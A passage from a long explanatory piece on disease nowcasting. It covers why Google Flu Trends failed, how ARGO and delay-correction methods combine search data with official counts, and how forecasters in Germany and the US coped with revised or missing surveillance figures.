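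These near misses point to a weakness of the method. The team fit the final model to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Among 50 million candidate queries, many will match so short a record by chance or because they are popular in winter. The team could remove the obvious cases, but a query that seems related to flu may also fit partly because of the season.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the estimates on 42 later weeks per region, which they had kept out of every earlier step, and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But a high correlation is weak evidence that the level is right, because a model that always doubles the true figure has a correlation of 1. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) make this point about the result in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. The test also covered only one flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues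 warned that worry among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could raise searches and produce a false alert.

### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

The model first failed in spring 2009, when it largely missed the spread of a new flu strain, H1N1, outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes the replacement that Google introduced that September, which used data from the first months of the pandemic and about 160 queries instead of 45.

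The second failure lasted longer. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The press noticed in early 2013, when the estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. A year earlier the estimate had already been about 65% too high, but flu levels were so low that winter that the gap in percentage points was only a fifth as large.

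Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which they thought had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the 2009 version of the model had done relatively well during earlier flu scares, and heavy coverage in 2012–13 cannot explain errors in the previous winter. They suspect changes to the search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu tracked the model's errors closely. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries and nobody outside the company could rerun the model.

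Whatever the cause, the formula shows why the error persisted. Suppose new search suggestions raise the number of flu searches by half, with no change in illness. In a week when 3.9% of visits are for flu-like illness, *Q* is now 1.5% instead of 1%, and the model's estimate is 5.8%. The next week, searches are still inflated and the two β values are unchanged, so the estimate is too high again. The CDC's figure arrives in the meantime and shows the gap, but the model does not use it as an input. Statisticians call this kind of change in the link between input and outcome *drift*. A static model can be accurate for years and then err in the same direction every week until somebody refits it.

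### What the latest official figure could have done

Google Flu Trends' errors tended to repeat, so past CDC figures could have been used to remove many of them. In weeks outside the fitted data, its estimates were off by 0.486 percentage points on average. A regression on earlier CDC figures and the week of the year did better, with an average error of 0.311 points, and adding the search estimate and its recent errors to the regression reduced the error to 0.232.

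Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler model, the persistence baseline. From March 2007 to August 2015, the whole period for which Google's estimates exist, it was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's originally published figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because it uses the CDC's figure for the previous week, which comes out on Friday, when the week being estimated is nearly over. Google updated its estimate daily, so an official who needed a number on Monday would have had to compare it with an older CDC figure. Using the older figure would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it in the worst years, because up to 2013 even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates of current flu than Google's model.

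Google revised the model again in 2013 to dampen spikes in searches. In the following season it was too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.211 points, slightly better than the 0.233 of a model with only past CDC figures and the week of the year. They then combined the two sources as follows:

$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + s_t$$

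*F* is the CDC's figure, *G* is Google's estimate, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is an adjustment for the week of the year. The two terms in brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks ago, which the analyst already knows. In the invented example, suppose that the true share two weeks ago was 3.0% and Google estimated 4.4% from the inflated searches, an error of 1.4 points. With a weight of 1 on Google's current estimate, −1 on that error and 0 on everything else, the new estimate is 5.8 − 1.4 = 4.4%. The truth is 3.9%, so the error falls from 1.9 points to 0.5. The correction works as long as this week's error resembles the error of two weeks ago, even if the analyst doesn't know why people are searching more.

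With these terms, the average error fell from 0.211 to 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few for the difference to be statistically significant, but it was significant across the ten federal health regions combined.

Kandula and Shaman judge Google Flu Trends more favorably, treating its estimates as input to another model. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on Google's current estimate plus the CDC's and Google's figures for the previous three weeks. This lag regression cut the squared error of Google's estimates by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when those estimates were badly wrong. The corrected estimates were also closer to the CDC's final figures than the CDC's own first release, even though that release came out later. The fairest reading seems to be that the searches contained timely information about flu,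 but Google's original design had no step that checked them against the reports already available. Google had shut the service down before this study, on 20 August 2015, according to *Algorithmic futures*, an essay on digital disease tracking.

### ARGO: past flu levels, searches and weekly refitting

Three months later Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, presented a model that builds the correction in from the start. The name stands for "autoregression with Google search data", and the equation joins the two kinds of model:

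$$y_t = \mu + (\alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_{52}\, y_{t-52}) + (\beta_1 X_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_{100}\, X_{100,t}) + \epsilon_t$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the logit of the CDC's percentage in week *t*. The first sum is an autoregressive model with a year of past values, so it includes the same week of the previous season. In the second sum, *X*<sub>i,t</sub> is the logarithm of the search volume for term *i* in the current week. Each of the 100 terms has its own weight, whereas Google's original model added all its queries into one number. If a term loses its connection to flu, ARGO can drop it and keep the others.

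Every week the analyst refits the model to the latest 104 weeks. That leaves 153 unknown numbers and only 104 observations, so ordinary least squares has no unique answer. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty and choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_t (\text{error}_t)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_j |\alpha_j| + \sum_i |\beta_i|\Big)$$

The penalty grows in proportion to the size of each weight, so a term gets a weight of exactly zero unless it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. On average, the model kept 14 of the 100 search terms each week. Its first list of candidates included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which often got a weight of zero.

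Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with five alternatives from March 2009 to July 2015, giving each method only the reports available at the time. The table shows each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, divided by that of the persistence baseline.

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
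| Searches only, refitted weekly | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Three past weeks only, refitted weekly | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus three past weeks, refitted weekly | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Last week's official figure | 1 | 1 |

The model in the second row uses no past flu levels, only searches with weights refitted every week. Refitting alone removes more than half of Google's error, so frozen weights caused much of that error. But over the whole period the refitted model is only slightly more accurate than using last week's flu figure as the estimate, and in 2012–13 it is less accurate. After a sudden change in how people search, most of the two-year fitting window still comes from before the change, so the weights adjust slowly. Adding past flu levels helps sooner, because last week's figure immediately keeps the estimate close to the recent level of flu.

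Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu badly but its direction fairly well. Yang and colleagues also correlated each method's week-to-week changes with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.71 for Google Flu Trends, 0.39 for the three-week autoregressive model, which reacted late to every change in direction, and 0.76 for ARGO. An earlier study, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, similarly found that adding Google's estimates to a continually refitted model of past flu levels cut its average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period.

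ARGO still made errors when one of its two sources was misleading. When H1N1 appeared in late April 2009, past seasons suggested that flu would be low, and the model underestimated it for a week before refitting gave more weight to the searches. At the height of the 2012–13 season, an unprecedented surge in searches caused ARGO to miss the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

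Yang and colleagues derive the equation by assuming that flu causes people to search, so each week's searches depend on that week's flu. Searches are a consequence of flu, like hospitals' orders for antiviral drugs, so they can help with a nowcast but not with a decision on limiting gatherings. News of a new restriction might itself prompt searches.

### Raw and cleaned search data since 2022

ARGO's successors have had to use search data of declining quality. Google Trends, which publicly reports the popularity of search terms on a scale from 0 to 100, uses a random sample of searches and draws a new one each day. It also reports zero whenever the number of searches falls below an undisclosed privacy threshold. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, downloaded the same 161 flu-related terms for 52 locations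 several times in early 2024. On 11 February, 64% of the values were zeros. Two weeks later the share was 84%, and by 21 April it was 87%. Americans had not stopped searching for flu in those two weeks, so Google had presumably changed how it produces the data, a drift in the input that counts of sick people would not reveal.

Djorno and colleagues then tested whether such data still help to forecast flu hospital admissions. Their benchmark is an ARIMA model, a classical time-series model. This version predicts the change in admissions from the previous week's change and the previous week's forecast error:

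$$d_t = c + \phi\, d_{t-1} + \theta\, e_{t-1} + (\beta_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_K x_{K,t}) + e_t$$

Here *d*<sub>t</sub> is the change in admissions in week *t*, *e*<sub>t</sub> is the forecast error, and each *x* is a search series. The benchmark leaves out the sum in brackets, which has up to 35 search series for each location. From 17 October 2022 to 27 April 2024, the model was refitted every week on the latest 104 weeks and used to forecast one week beyond the last report. Admission reports arrive a week late, so search data for the target week is already available at the time of the forecast.

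Before using the searches, they cleaned them in three steps. First, they grouped terms that rise and fall together and asked Google for the combined volume, which is more often above the privacy threshold. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were reported as zero in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, but the three combined were reported as zero in only 40%. Second, they smoothed each series using only past weeks, so that the forecast used no future information. Third, they removed long-run trends, such as a term slowly going out of use. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the ARIMA model without searches, so values below 1 are improvements.

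| Search data added to ARIMA | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw searches made the forecasts worse, even though the model had past admissions as inputs and re-estimated its weights every week. Those two features protect against a shift in the level of the searches, but not against noise. With up to 35 extra weights to estimate from 104 weeks of data, a model can easily fit chance patterns. ARGO's penalty would have set many of these weights to zero. The ARIMA equation has no such penalty, which may be part of why the raw searches made the forecasts so much worse.

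The national figure of 0.42 compares squared errors, so the typical error fell by about 35%, not 58%. It also covers only 80 weeks, and a few weeks around the peaks can account for most of the squared error. A paired *t*-test found no significant difference between the two national models (*p* = 0.37), while the Diebold–Mariano test found a barely significant one (*p* = 0.044). The evidence from the states is stronger. Cleaned searches improved the forecasts in 88% of states, and a *t*-test on all 4,080 state forecasts gave a very small *p*-value, although these forecasts are far from independent because flu rises and falls in many states at once.

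Results for COVID-19 are also mixed. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that search data slightly improved a neural network's forecasts while admissions were rising but made them worse at peaks and during declines. The final model did not use searches. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026), Velichko and Mahmoud used gradient boosting to forecast several COVID-19 series up to 14 days ahead, with and without a related search term. Adding searches for "loss of smell" cut the error in forecasts of reported cases by about 10%. Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests less accurate on average.

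Searches for loss of smell also show that the timing of searches relative to cases can change. In studies that Velichko and Mahmoud review, these searches ran one to three weeks ahead of reported cases in some countries and periods, presumably because infected people looked up the symptom before they got a test. In other studies the searches coincided with rising cases or followed them, especially after news reports had publicized the symptom. A weight estimated when searches ran ahead of cases would be wrong when they coincided with cases or followed them.

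### New outbreaks with little case history

Flu in the United States is an easy case for a combined model because it has years of weekly figures to learn from, while a new outbreak has only a handful. *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information* (Aiken, McGough and colleagues, 2020) tested three simple models on five outbreaks in countries with little or no recent history of the disease. One used only the last available case count, one used only Google searches for the current week, and the third, a small version of ARGO, used both. The paper refitted each model weekly on all the data up to that point, and assumed that official counts arrive either one or two weeks late. The table gives the typical error as a share of the average count, first for the one-week delay and then for the two-week delay.

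| Outbreak | Last count only | Searches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 0.55 / 2.10 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.69 |
| Zika, Colombia | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 0.81 / 1.40 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 1.37 |
| Plague, Madagascar | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| Cholera, Yemen | 0.23 / 0.48 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 0.22 / 0.44 |

With a one-week reporting delay, the last count alone does about as well as searches or better in every outbreak, and adding searches gives a clear gain only for yellow fever and Zika. A second week of delay makes every forecast from past counts worse, but the search model's error barely changes because its inputs are still current. In Angola, the count-only model became useless, while the search model kept an error of 0.59. Search data are therefore most useful where reporting is slowest. They also tended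 to carry most weight early in an outbreak, when there were few counts.

Search-based models have the most trouble in places without long records of past cases. Ginsberg and colleagues could test 50 million queries against years of CDC data. Aiken and colleagues had no such record, so they used common sense to choose terms such as "ebola" for the 2018 outbreak in Congo and "cholera" for Yemen. People who were only curious about the news would search for the same words. In both countries, news coverage and searches spiked early, ahead of the cases, and Aiken and colleagues think this is one reason searches added so little there. Few people in the affected areas had internet access, so many of the searches may have come from the capital, far from the patients.

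Refitting can correct for such a spike when official counts keep coming, but a model with ten weeks of data has little to refit on. It can still give the searches no weight. Aiken and colleagues repeated the test with the bulletins that health authorities had published during each outbreak, including their incomplete counts for recent weeks. For Zika, the model combining searches and case counts was off by 16% on average in its estimate for the first week without an official figure, compared with 31% for the model using case counts alone. For cholera in Yemen, the two models' errors were identical to the last decimal, which suggests that the penalty had set the weight on searches to zero, leaving a model based only on past cases.

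## When the latest figures are missing: Germany in 2024–25 and the US data gap of autumn 2025

In their main test, Aiken and colleagues assumed that official counts arrive late but are correct when they come. An official forecasting hospital admissions may have to deal with more than late counts. This week's travel may not have been measured yet. Hospitals may have recorded last week's admissions, but the health agency has not published them. Or the agency may have published 165 admissions and will raise the figure to 220 when the slower hospitals send in their records. An unmeasured factor or unreported outcome leaves a gap in the table, but a figure that will later change looks like any other number.

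### The cost of filling in a factor

A small invented example gives the size of the error from an unmeasured factor. Suppose an outcome *Y* depends on one factor *X*, and *X* depends on its own previous value:

$$Y_t = 2X_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + u_t$$

Both errors, ε and *u*, have variance 1 and are independent from one period to the next. The analyst knows the coefficients 2 and 0.9 exactly, so any extra error comes from missing data. If she observes *X*<sub>t</sub>, she predicts 2*X*<sub>t</sub> and is typically off by 1, the standard deviation of ε.

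Now suppose the last measurement of *X* is *h* periods old. Applying the rule for *X* repeatedly gives

$$X_t = 0.9^h X_{t-h} + u_t + 0.9\,u_{t-1} + \dots + 0.9^{h-1}u_{t-h+1}$$

The best forecast of *X*<sub>t</sub> is 0.9<sup>h</sup>*X*<sub>t−h</sub>, and the remaining terms are its error. Their variances add up to *v*<sub>h</sub> = 1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81<sup>h−1</sup>. *X* has a coefficient of 2 in *Y*, which multiplies this variance by 4, and ε adds 1, so the error in *Y* has a variance of 4*v*<sub>h</sub> + 1. For a measurement two periods old, *v* is 1.81, so the error in *Y* has a variance of 8.24 and a typical size of √8.24 ≈ 2.87.

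| Age of the last *X* | Typical error with *X* forecast | Typical error with the old *X* used unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 1 | 1 |
| 1 period | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| 2 periods | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| 4 periods | 3.60 | 3.93 |

The first missing period raises the error the most, and each additional one raises it by less. The error can never exceed 4.70, the typical error of always predicting the average of *Y* without any information about *X*.

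The analyst can also skip the forecast of *X* and regress *Y* directly on the last available *X*. Substituting the long equation for *X*<sub>t</sub> into the equation for *Y* gives a weight of 2 × 0.9<sup>h</sup>, which is 1.31 for a measurement four periods old. If that measurement was 10, she can forecast *X* as 6.56 and double it, or multiply 10 by 1.31. Both give 13.1, with the same typical error of 3.60. A regressor trained on examples in which *X* is four periods old therefore fills the gap implicitly. But the training examples must have the same delay as the data used for the forecast. Training on complete historical tables gives a weight of 2, and applying it to a four-period-old value raises the typical error to 3.93 (last column).

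Direct regression needs a separate fit for each pattern of missing data. With four factors, each on time, one week late or two weeks late, there are 81 patterns. An analyst who forecasts each factor separately needs only one outcome model. The two approaches also no longer give identical forecasts once the weights must be estimated from a short record, as with the direct and iterated forecasts that Green and colleagues compared.

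If the relationship between the factor and the outcome is curved, plugging in the single best forecast of the factor gives the wrong average outcome. For example, if the outcome doubles with each unit of *X*, starting from 1 at *X* = 0, and *X* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the outcome will be either 1 or 4, with an average of 2.5. Plugging in the best guess for *X*, which is 1, gives 2. Running the model on many plausible values of *X* and averaging the results corrects this error.

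Recent outcomes can make up for much of a missing factor. In the example, suppose measurements of *X* stopped four periods ago but the last three values of *Y* are available. Each value of *Y* gives a rough estimate of *X* at the time. Combining them optimally reduces the typical error from 3.60 to 2.38, almost as low as with a value of *X* one period old.

### When the first report is too low

If the outcome itself is unreported, the model has to forecast further ahead. In the five-week flu series from the first section (100, 120, 150, 180 and 220 admissions), suppose that the 220 is not out yet. The autoregressive model then starts from 180 and needs two steps to reach week 6, which gives 267 instead of 268. The two forecasts are close because admissions grew steadily. If admissions had dropped to 170 in the unreported week, the model would still forecast 267, but it would forecast 207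 if the 170 had been reported.

An incomplete figure can be worse than a missing one. If the agency first reports 165 admissions for week 5, admissions seem to have peaked at 180, and the model forecasts 201 for a week that will probably have about 268.

Germany's data on severe acute respiratory infections (SARI) come from about 70 hospitals, which cover roughly 6% of the country's hospitalizations. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) found in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* that the first release contains about 75% of the eventual count on average. Corrections become negligible after three weeks, but until then the end of the curve routinely dips even while admissions are rising.

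According to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Germany for part of the COVID-19 pandemic used thresholds on its seven-day hospitalization incidence to set the level of restrictions. The indicator counted patients by the date a health office registered their infection, even if they entered hospital much later. Its most recent values were therefore far too low, and a government comparing them with a fixed threshold would tend to act late.

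### Three ways to handle incomplete counts

Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, compare several remedies. Let *N*(*d*) be the count for a given week as it stands *d* weeks after its first release, *N*(∞) the final count, and π(*d*) the share of the final count that has usually arrived by then. The simplest remedy scales the count up:

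$$\hat N(\infty) = \frac{N(d)}{\pi(d)}$$

With π = 0.75, a first release of 165 becomes 220, and the forecasting model uses 220 as if it were the real figure. This removes the false dip but gives the forecaster too much confidence, because 220 is itself an estimate. To allow for this, Beesley and colleagues draw many possible final counts from a normal distribution centered on the scaled-up figure, cut off so that no draw is below the count already reported. They fit the forecasting model to each draw and combine the forecasts. The variance of that distribution is

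$$\frac{|1-\pi(d)|}{\pi(d)^2}\,N(d)$$

Scaling up 165 admissions at 75% completeness gives 220, with a standard deviation of about 9. Scaling up 11 cases at 5% completeness also gives 220, but with a standard deviation of about 65. The formula treats completeness, π, as known, so the spread is too narrow when completeness varies from week to week.

A second remedy is to drop the newest point and forecast from the older, more complete ones. This requires no estimate of π, but it discards any sign of a change of direction in the newest point.

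The third is to model the delay and the epidemic together. The forecasting model describes the final counts, and an extra term links them to the partial counts that the analyst actually has:

$$\log E[N(d)] = \log E[N(\infty)] + \log \pi(d)$$

*E* stands for the expected value. For a first release at 75% completeness, the extra term is −0.29, which lowers the predicted count so that missing reports aren't mistaken for a fall in illness. The older, complete weeks and the newest, partial ones then both contribute to the estimated trend. Researchers often estimate π at the same time as the parameters of the disease model. Beesley and colleagues propose estimating π beforehand and holding it fixed, so that ordinary software can fit the disease model. The method works only for models that predict the logarithm of the count, which excludes the standard compartmental models (which divide a population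 into susceptible, infectious and recovered people).

Their two data sets differ greatly in how complete the first counts are. For dengue in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009, they used the diagnosis and reporting dates of over 53,000 laboratory-confirmed cases to reconstruct what weekly bulletins would have contained. The first bulletin for a given week would have included only about 5% of that week's cases, and most of the others would have arrived over the next six weeks. Dropping only the newest week would therefore help little, because the preceding weeks are also seriously incomplete.

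For flu-like illness in the United States from 2010 to 2019, the first release contained 70–90% of the final count. Later revisions could also lower a count, as they often did in Vermont in 2017–18 because of excluded providers or other changes. Some joint models describe the cases added each week and fail when that number is negative, so Beesley and colleagues model the running total instead. The national share in the first release also rose over the years. If a forecaster scaled up the first release using a 70% share from old seasons when the current share was 90%, the estimate would be 29% too high.

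Correcting for the reporting delay almost always made forecasts more accurate and brought more outcomes inside the stated intervals, in the dengue and flu data and in simulations. Some correction methods depend on good knowledge of past reporting or on high-quality outside data. Where neither exists, Beesley and colleagues suggest dropping recent data points or testing how much the forecast changes under different assumptions about how complete the data are.

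Estimating π usually takes an archive of old versions of the data, because final counts don't show what was first reported. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting delays*, tried to infer delays without one. In Spain's first COVID-19 wave, reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the reported number of infectious people peaked 22 days later. In a simple compartmental model, deaths and recoveries are each proportional to the number of people infectious at the time, so all three curves should peak together. Ma and colleagues searched for delays that would realign the three curves, removed those delays and forecast from the corrected series. In eight regions, this reduced forecast errors by up to 50%. However, the method treats any departure from the simple model as a reporting delay, so it would mistake a real change in the death rate during the wave for one.

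### Testing on the figures available at the time

Revisions also distort the tests researchers use to choose between models. Testing on today's revised data gives each model information that nobody had on the day of the forecast. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*

They began with an autoregressive model that predicts the COVID-19 case rate 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions. Its inputs are the latest weekly average of the case rate and the averages 7 and 14 days earlier. To this they added one outside indicator *X* at a time, with the same three lags:

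$$Q_\tau(Y_{t+a}) = \alpha + \beta_0 Y_t + \beta_1 Y_{t-7} + \beta_2 Y_{t-14} + \gamma_0 X_t + \gamma_1 X_{t-7} + \gamma_2 X_{t-14}$$

*Q*<sub>τ</sub> is a quantile, the value that the outcome will stay below with probability τ, and *a* is the horizon in days. Fitting seven quantiles gives a median and three prediction intervals. Each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, the researchers refitted the models on the latest 21 days of data as they stood that day.

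Three of the indicators came from insurance claims for doctor visits, one from an online survey that asked people whether they knew someone sick nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. Claims arrived three to five days late and then grew in a fairly regular way as more paperwork came in. Survey results took two days and hardly ever changed. Case counts were only a day late, but their revisions were erratic. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike stayed in the data until a correction on 19 October lowered it and changed all the earlier values.

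All the models beat the persistence baseline on average, but the best model's WIS was only about 20% lower than the baseline's, and about 10% lower at the longest horizons. Two of the claims indicators gave the largest gains over the plain autoregressive model at short horizons, and the survey gave the largest at long ones. To check that the gains did not come merely from adding inputs to the model, McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history, and the gains vanished.

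The indicators helped mostly when cases were flat or falling, but planners most need warning of a rise. When cases were rising, the typical forecast was too low, and some of the models using claims data did worse than the model using past cases alone. Only the model using Google search data beat it on average in those periods. But the search data were also the only indicator that McDonald and colleagues did not test using the values available at the time. Those data were at least a week late throughout 2020, and the test used the final values with no delay, on the grounds that such data could in principle be published at once. A forecaster in 2020 would have gained less from them.

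Repeating the experiment with finalized data for every indicator made scores up to 10% better than testing with the data available when each forecast was made. That difference is as large as the models' whole advantage over the baseline at the longest horizons. The ranking of the models also changed. Two of the claims indicators both measure the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, but come from different companies' records. With finalized data, the models using them did about equally well, and both clearly beat the autoregressive model. With the data available at the time, the model using the more heavily revised indicator did no better than one using past cases alone. An analyst who tested only on finalized data might have paid for that indicator without getting better forecasts.

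McDonald and colleagues did not try to predict the revisions before using the claims data, though they expect this would help. They also made their forecasts for small regions. The benefit of the indicators was less clear for whole states, where case counts are less noisy.

### Germany's forecasting hub

Germany's forecasting system corrects the latest figures centrally. Wolffram and colleagues run one simple nowcasting model and give its output to every forecasting team, so no team has to manage old versions of the data itself. During the pandemic, some forecasting hubs (projects that collect predictions from many teams in a common format) had instead avoided the problem by counting cases by report date, and others had discarded the newest data points.

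The nowcast starts from a table called a reporting triangle, in which each row is a week of illness and each column is a delay. Here is an invented one:

| Week | In the first release | Added one week later | Added two weeks later | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 240 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 280 | ? | 1,330 |
| 4 | 1,200 | ? | ? | 1,200 |

The nowcast for the four weeks is 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600, so admissions are still rising, although the last column suggests that they have begun to fall. After one week, weeks 1 to 3 had gained 720 admissions on top of 2,700, a ratio of 0.267, so week 4 should gain about 320. After two weeks, weeks 1 and 2 had gained another 110 on top of 2,090, a ratio of 0.053. That adds 70 to week 3 and, after the first correction, 80 to week 4.

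The real system estimates these ratios from the latest 15 weeks and allows for delays of up to four weeks. To measure the nowcast's typical error, it repeats the procedure with the data available in earlier weeks and compares the predicted additions with the actual ones. These errors give a range of possible values for each recent week. The system turns this range into 39 possible versions of the recent past, runs the forecasting model on each and averages the forecasts, so that the final forecast reflects the uncertainty about recent weeks.

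The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, publishes no SARI data between Christmas and New Year, which can distort the nowcast. If week 2 in the table had no first release and all 1,140 of its early admissions appeared a week later, the first ratio would rise from 0.267 to 0.9, and the nowcast for week 4 would be 2,400 instead of 1,600. Wolffram and colleagues avoid this by removing such weeks from the triangle.

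A retrospective test of the system covered November 2023 to September 2024 and used three forecasting models: a seasonal autoregressive model for counts, gradient boosting and a neural network. Nowcasting the newest data point gave better forecasts than dropping it, and only slightly worse ones than complete data would have given. An average of the three models did best overall. But the season had two peaks close together, unlike any earlier year in the data, and in the first weeks of 2024 the combined forecast implied that the peak had passed when a higher one was still to come.

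*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a live test in which a hub used eight models for two indicators, hospital admissions for SARI and visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections (ARI). Confirmed cases of flu and of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) had one forecasting model each. Because all these series undergo revision, the hub combined the forecasting models with a nowcasting step.

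The nowcasts were generally accurate, but some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. Most of the forecasting models beat simple benchmarks, and most of the differences from the persistence baseline were statistically significant once the evaluation included separate forecasts for each age group. A single national series gives only one new outcome per week, too few in one season to separate good models from lucky ones. Age groups add evidence, but less than their number suggests, because they tend to rise and fall together. The baseline was also fairly strong, at least in the design that Wolffram and colleagues tested, because it carried forward the nowcast instead of the raw first release. In the invented table, it would start from 1,600, and starting it from the first release of 1,200 would make every other model look better than it was.

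Forecasts were again weakest around the peaks. Many models produced curves that were too flat and turned down too soon. They forecast the SARI peak for late January, but it came in mid-February. A hospital that relied on them to decide when to end its winter staffing would have ended it two or three weeks early. Part of the flatness may come from averaging. If the peak could fall in any of five weeks, the average of the five possible curves is lower and broader than each of them. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

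### Six weeks without national flu reports

Nowcasting relies on partial counts, and in autumn 2025 even those stopped in the United States. The federal government shut down on 1 October after Congress failed to agree on funding. Murillo's *CDC data blackout during shutdown raising flu season concerns* (2025) reported that the CDC stopped releasing its usual data and sent home many of the people who track respiratory diseases. The last weekly flu report before the gap covered the week ending 20 September, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. At the end of October, PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) noted that the series on hospital admissions, emergency visits and positive tests had not been updated since 26 September.

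States could fill only part of the gap, because some of their own reports depended on federal data. Georgia paused its weekly flu report for that reason, according to *Outbreak Outlook* by Rivers, an epidemiologist who writes a newsletter on outbreaks. Pennsylvania's figures on hospital admissions had not changed in over a month. Each week, Rivers and her team checked the health department websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In *Flu and RSV begin to stir*, published in the fifth week of the gap, she estimated that flu-like illness accounted for roughly 1–2% of outpatient and emergency visits.

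The state figures gave a reasonable picture of the level of illness, but they did not form a series that a model could use. One state published the share of emergency visits, another the number of confirmed cases, and another only hospital admissions. Arizona's latest figures were from 19 October, Arkansas had little data, and Nevada had published nothing since a network outage in the summer.

Other sources did not depend on the government. PopHIVE, a public health data project, kept showing trends from a large database of electronic health records and from Google searches. The pharmacy chain Walgreens launched a tracker for flu and COVID-19, according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown*. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, November 11* (2025) could update only one of its four usual national measures, the virus concentration in wastewater from WastewaterSCAN, a non-federal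 monitoring program.

The CDC updated its flu data on 14 November, with figures up to 8 November, as Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children* reported. Six weekly reports, for the weeks ending 27 September to 1 November, had not appeared on time. Most of the figures still existed because laboratories and hospitals had kept recording them. The CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) for the week ending 4 October gives 48,237 laboratory tests, of which 0.4% were positive, and 899 hospital admissions with confirmed flu. Flu-like illness made up 1.6% of outpatient visits, within the range that Rivers later compiled from state data. When the CDC compiled the report, it did not yet have that week's figures for deaths and nursing-home cases.

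The federal wastewater data took longer to return. After the government reopened, Axios found that the figures had not changed since before the shutdown, and a health department spokesperson said that all updates were returning to normal. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, November 25* (2025) reported that the wastewater data were back that week.

It is unclear whether the gap delayed the season's first flu forecasts. By 10 December, FluSight was publishing state forecasts for that week and the next two, according to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025). On the same page, the CDC warned that low reporting by hospitals could affect the forecasts for places including Texas, Virginia and the country as a whole. Hospitals that don't report at all are a different problem from late reports, because their patients may never be counted.

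The data gap probably did little lasting harm to the forecasts, mainly because of its timing. In the week ending 15 November, the CDC still rated flu activity as low, though increasing. A forecaster starting in late November had most of the admissions figures that had been missing, and had not missed a turning point. A six-week gap starting in late December could have hidden an entire peak.

### Forecasting after the outcome series stops

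On 12 November 2025, two days before publication resumed, the latest US flu report had figures only up to 20 September. A forecast for the week ending 15 November, normally one or two weeks ahead of the latest data, was therefore eight weeks ahead.

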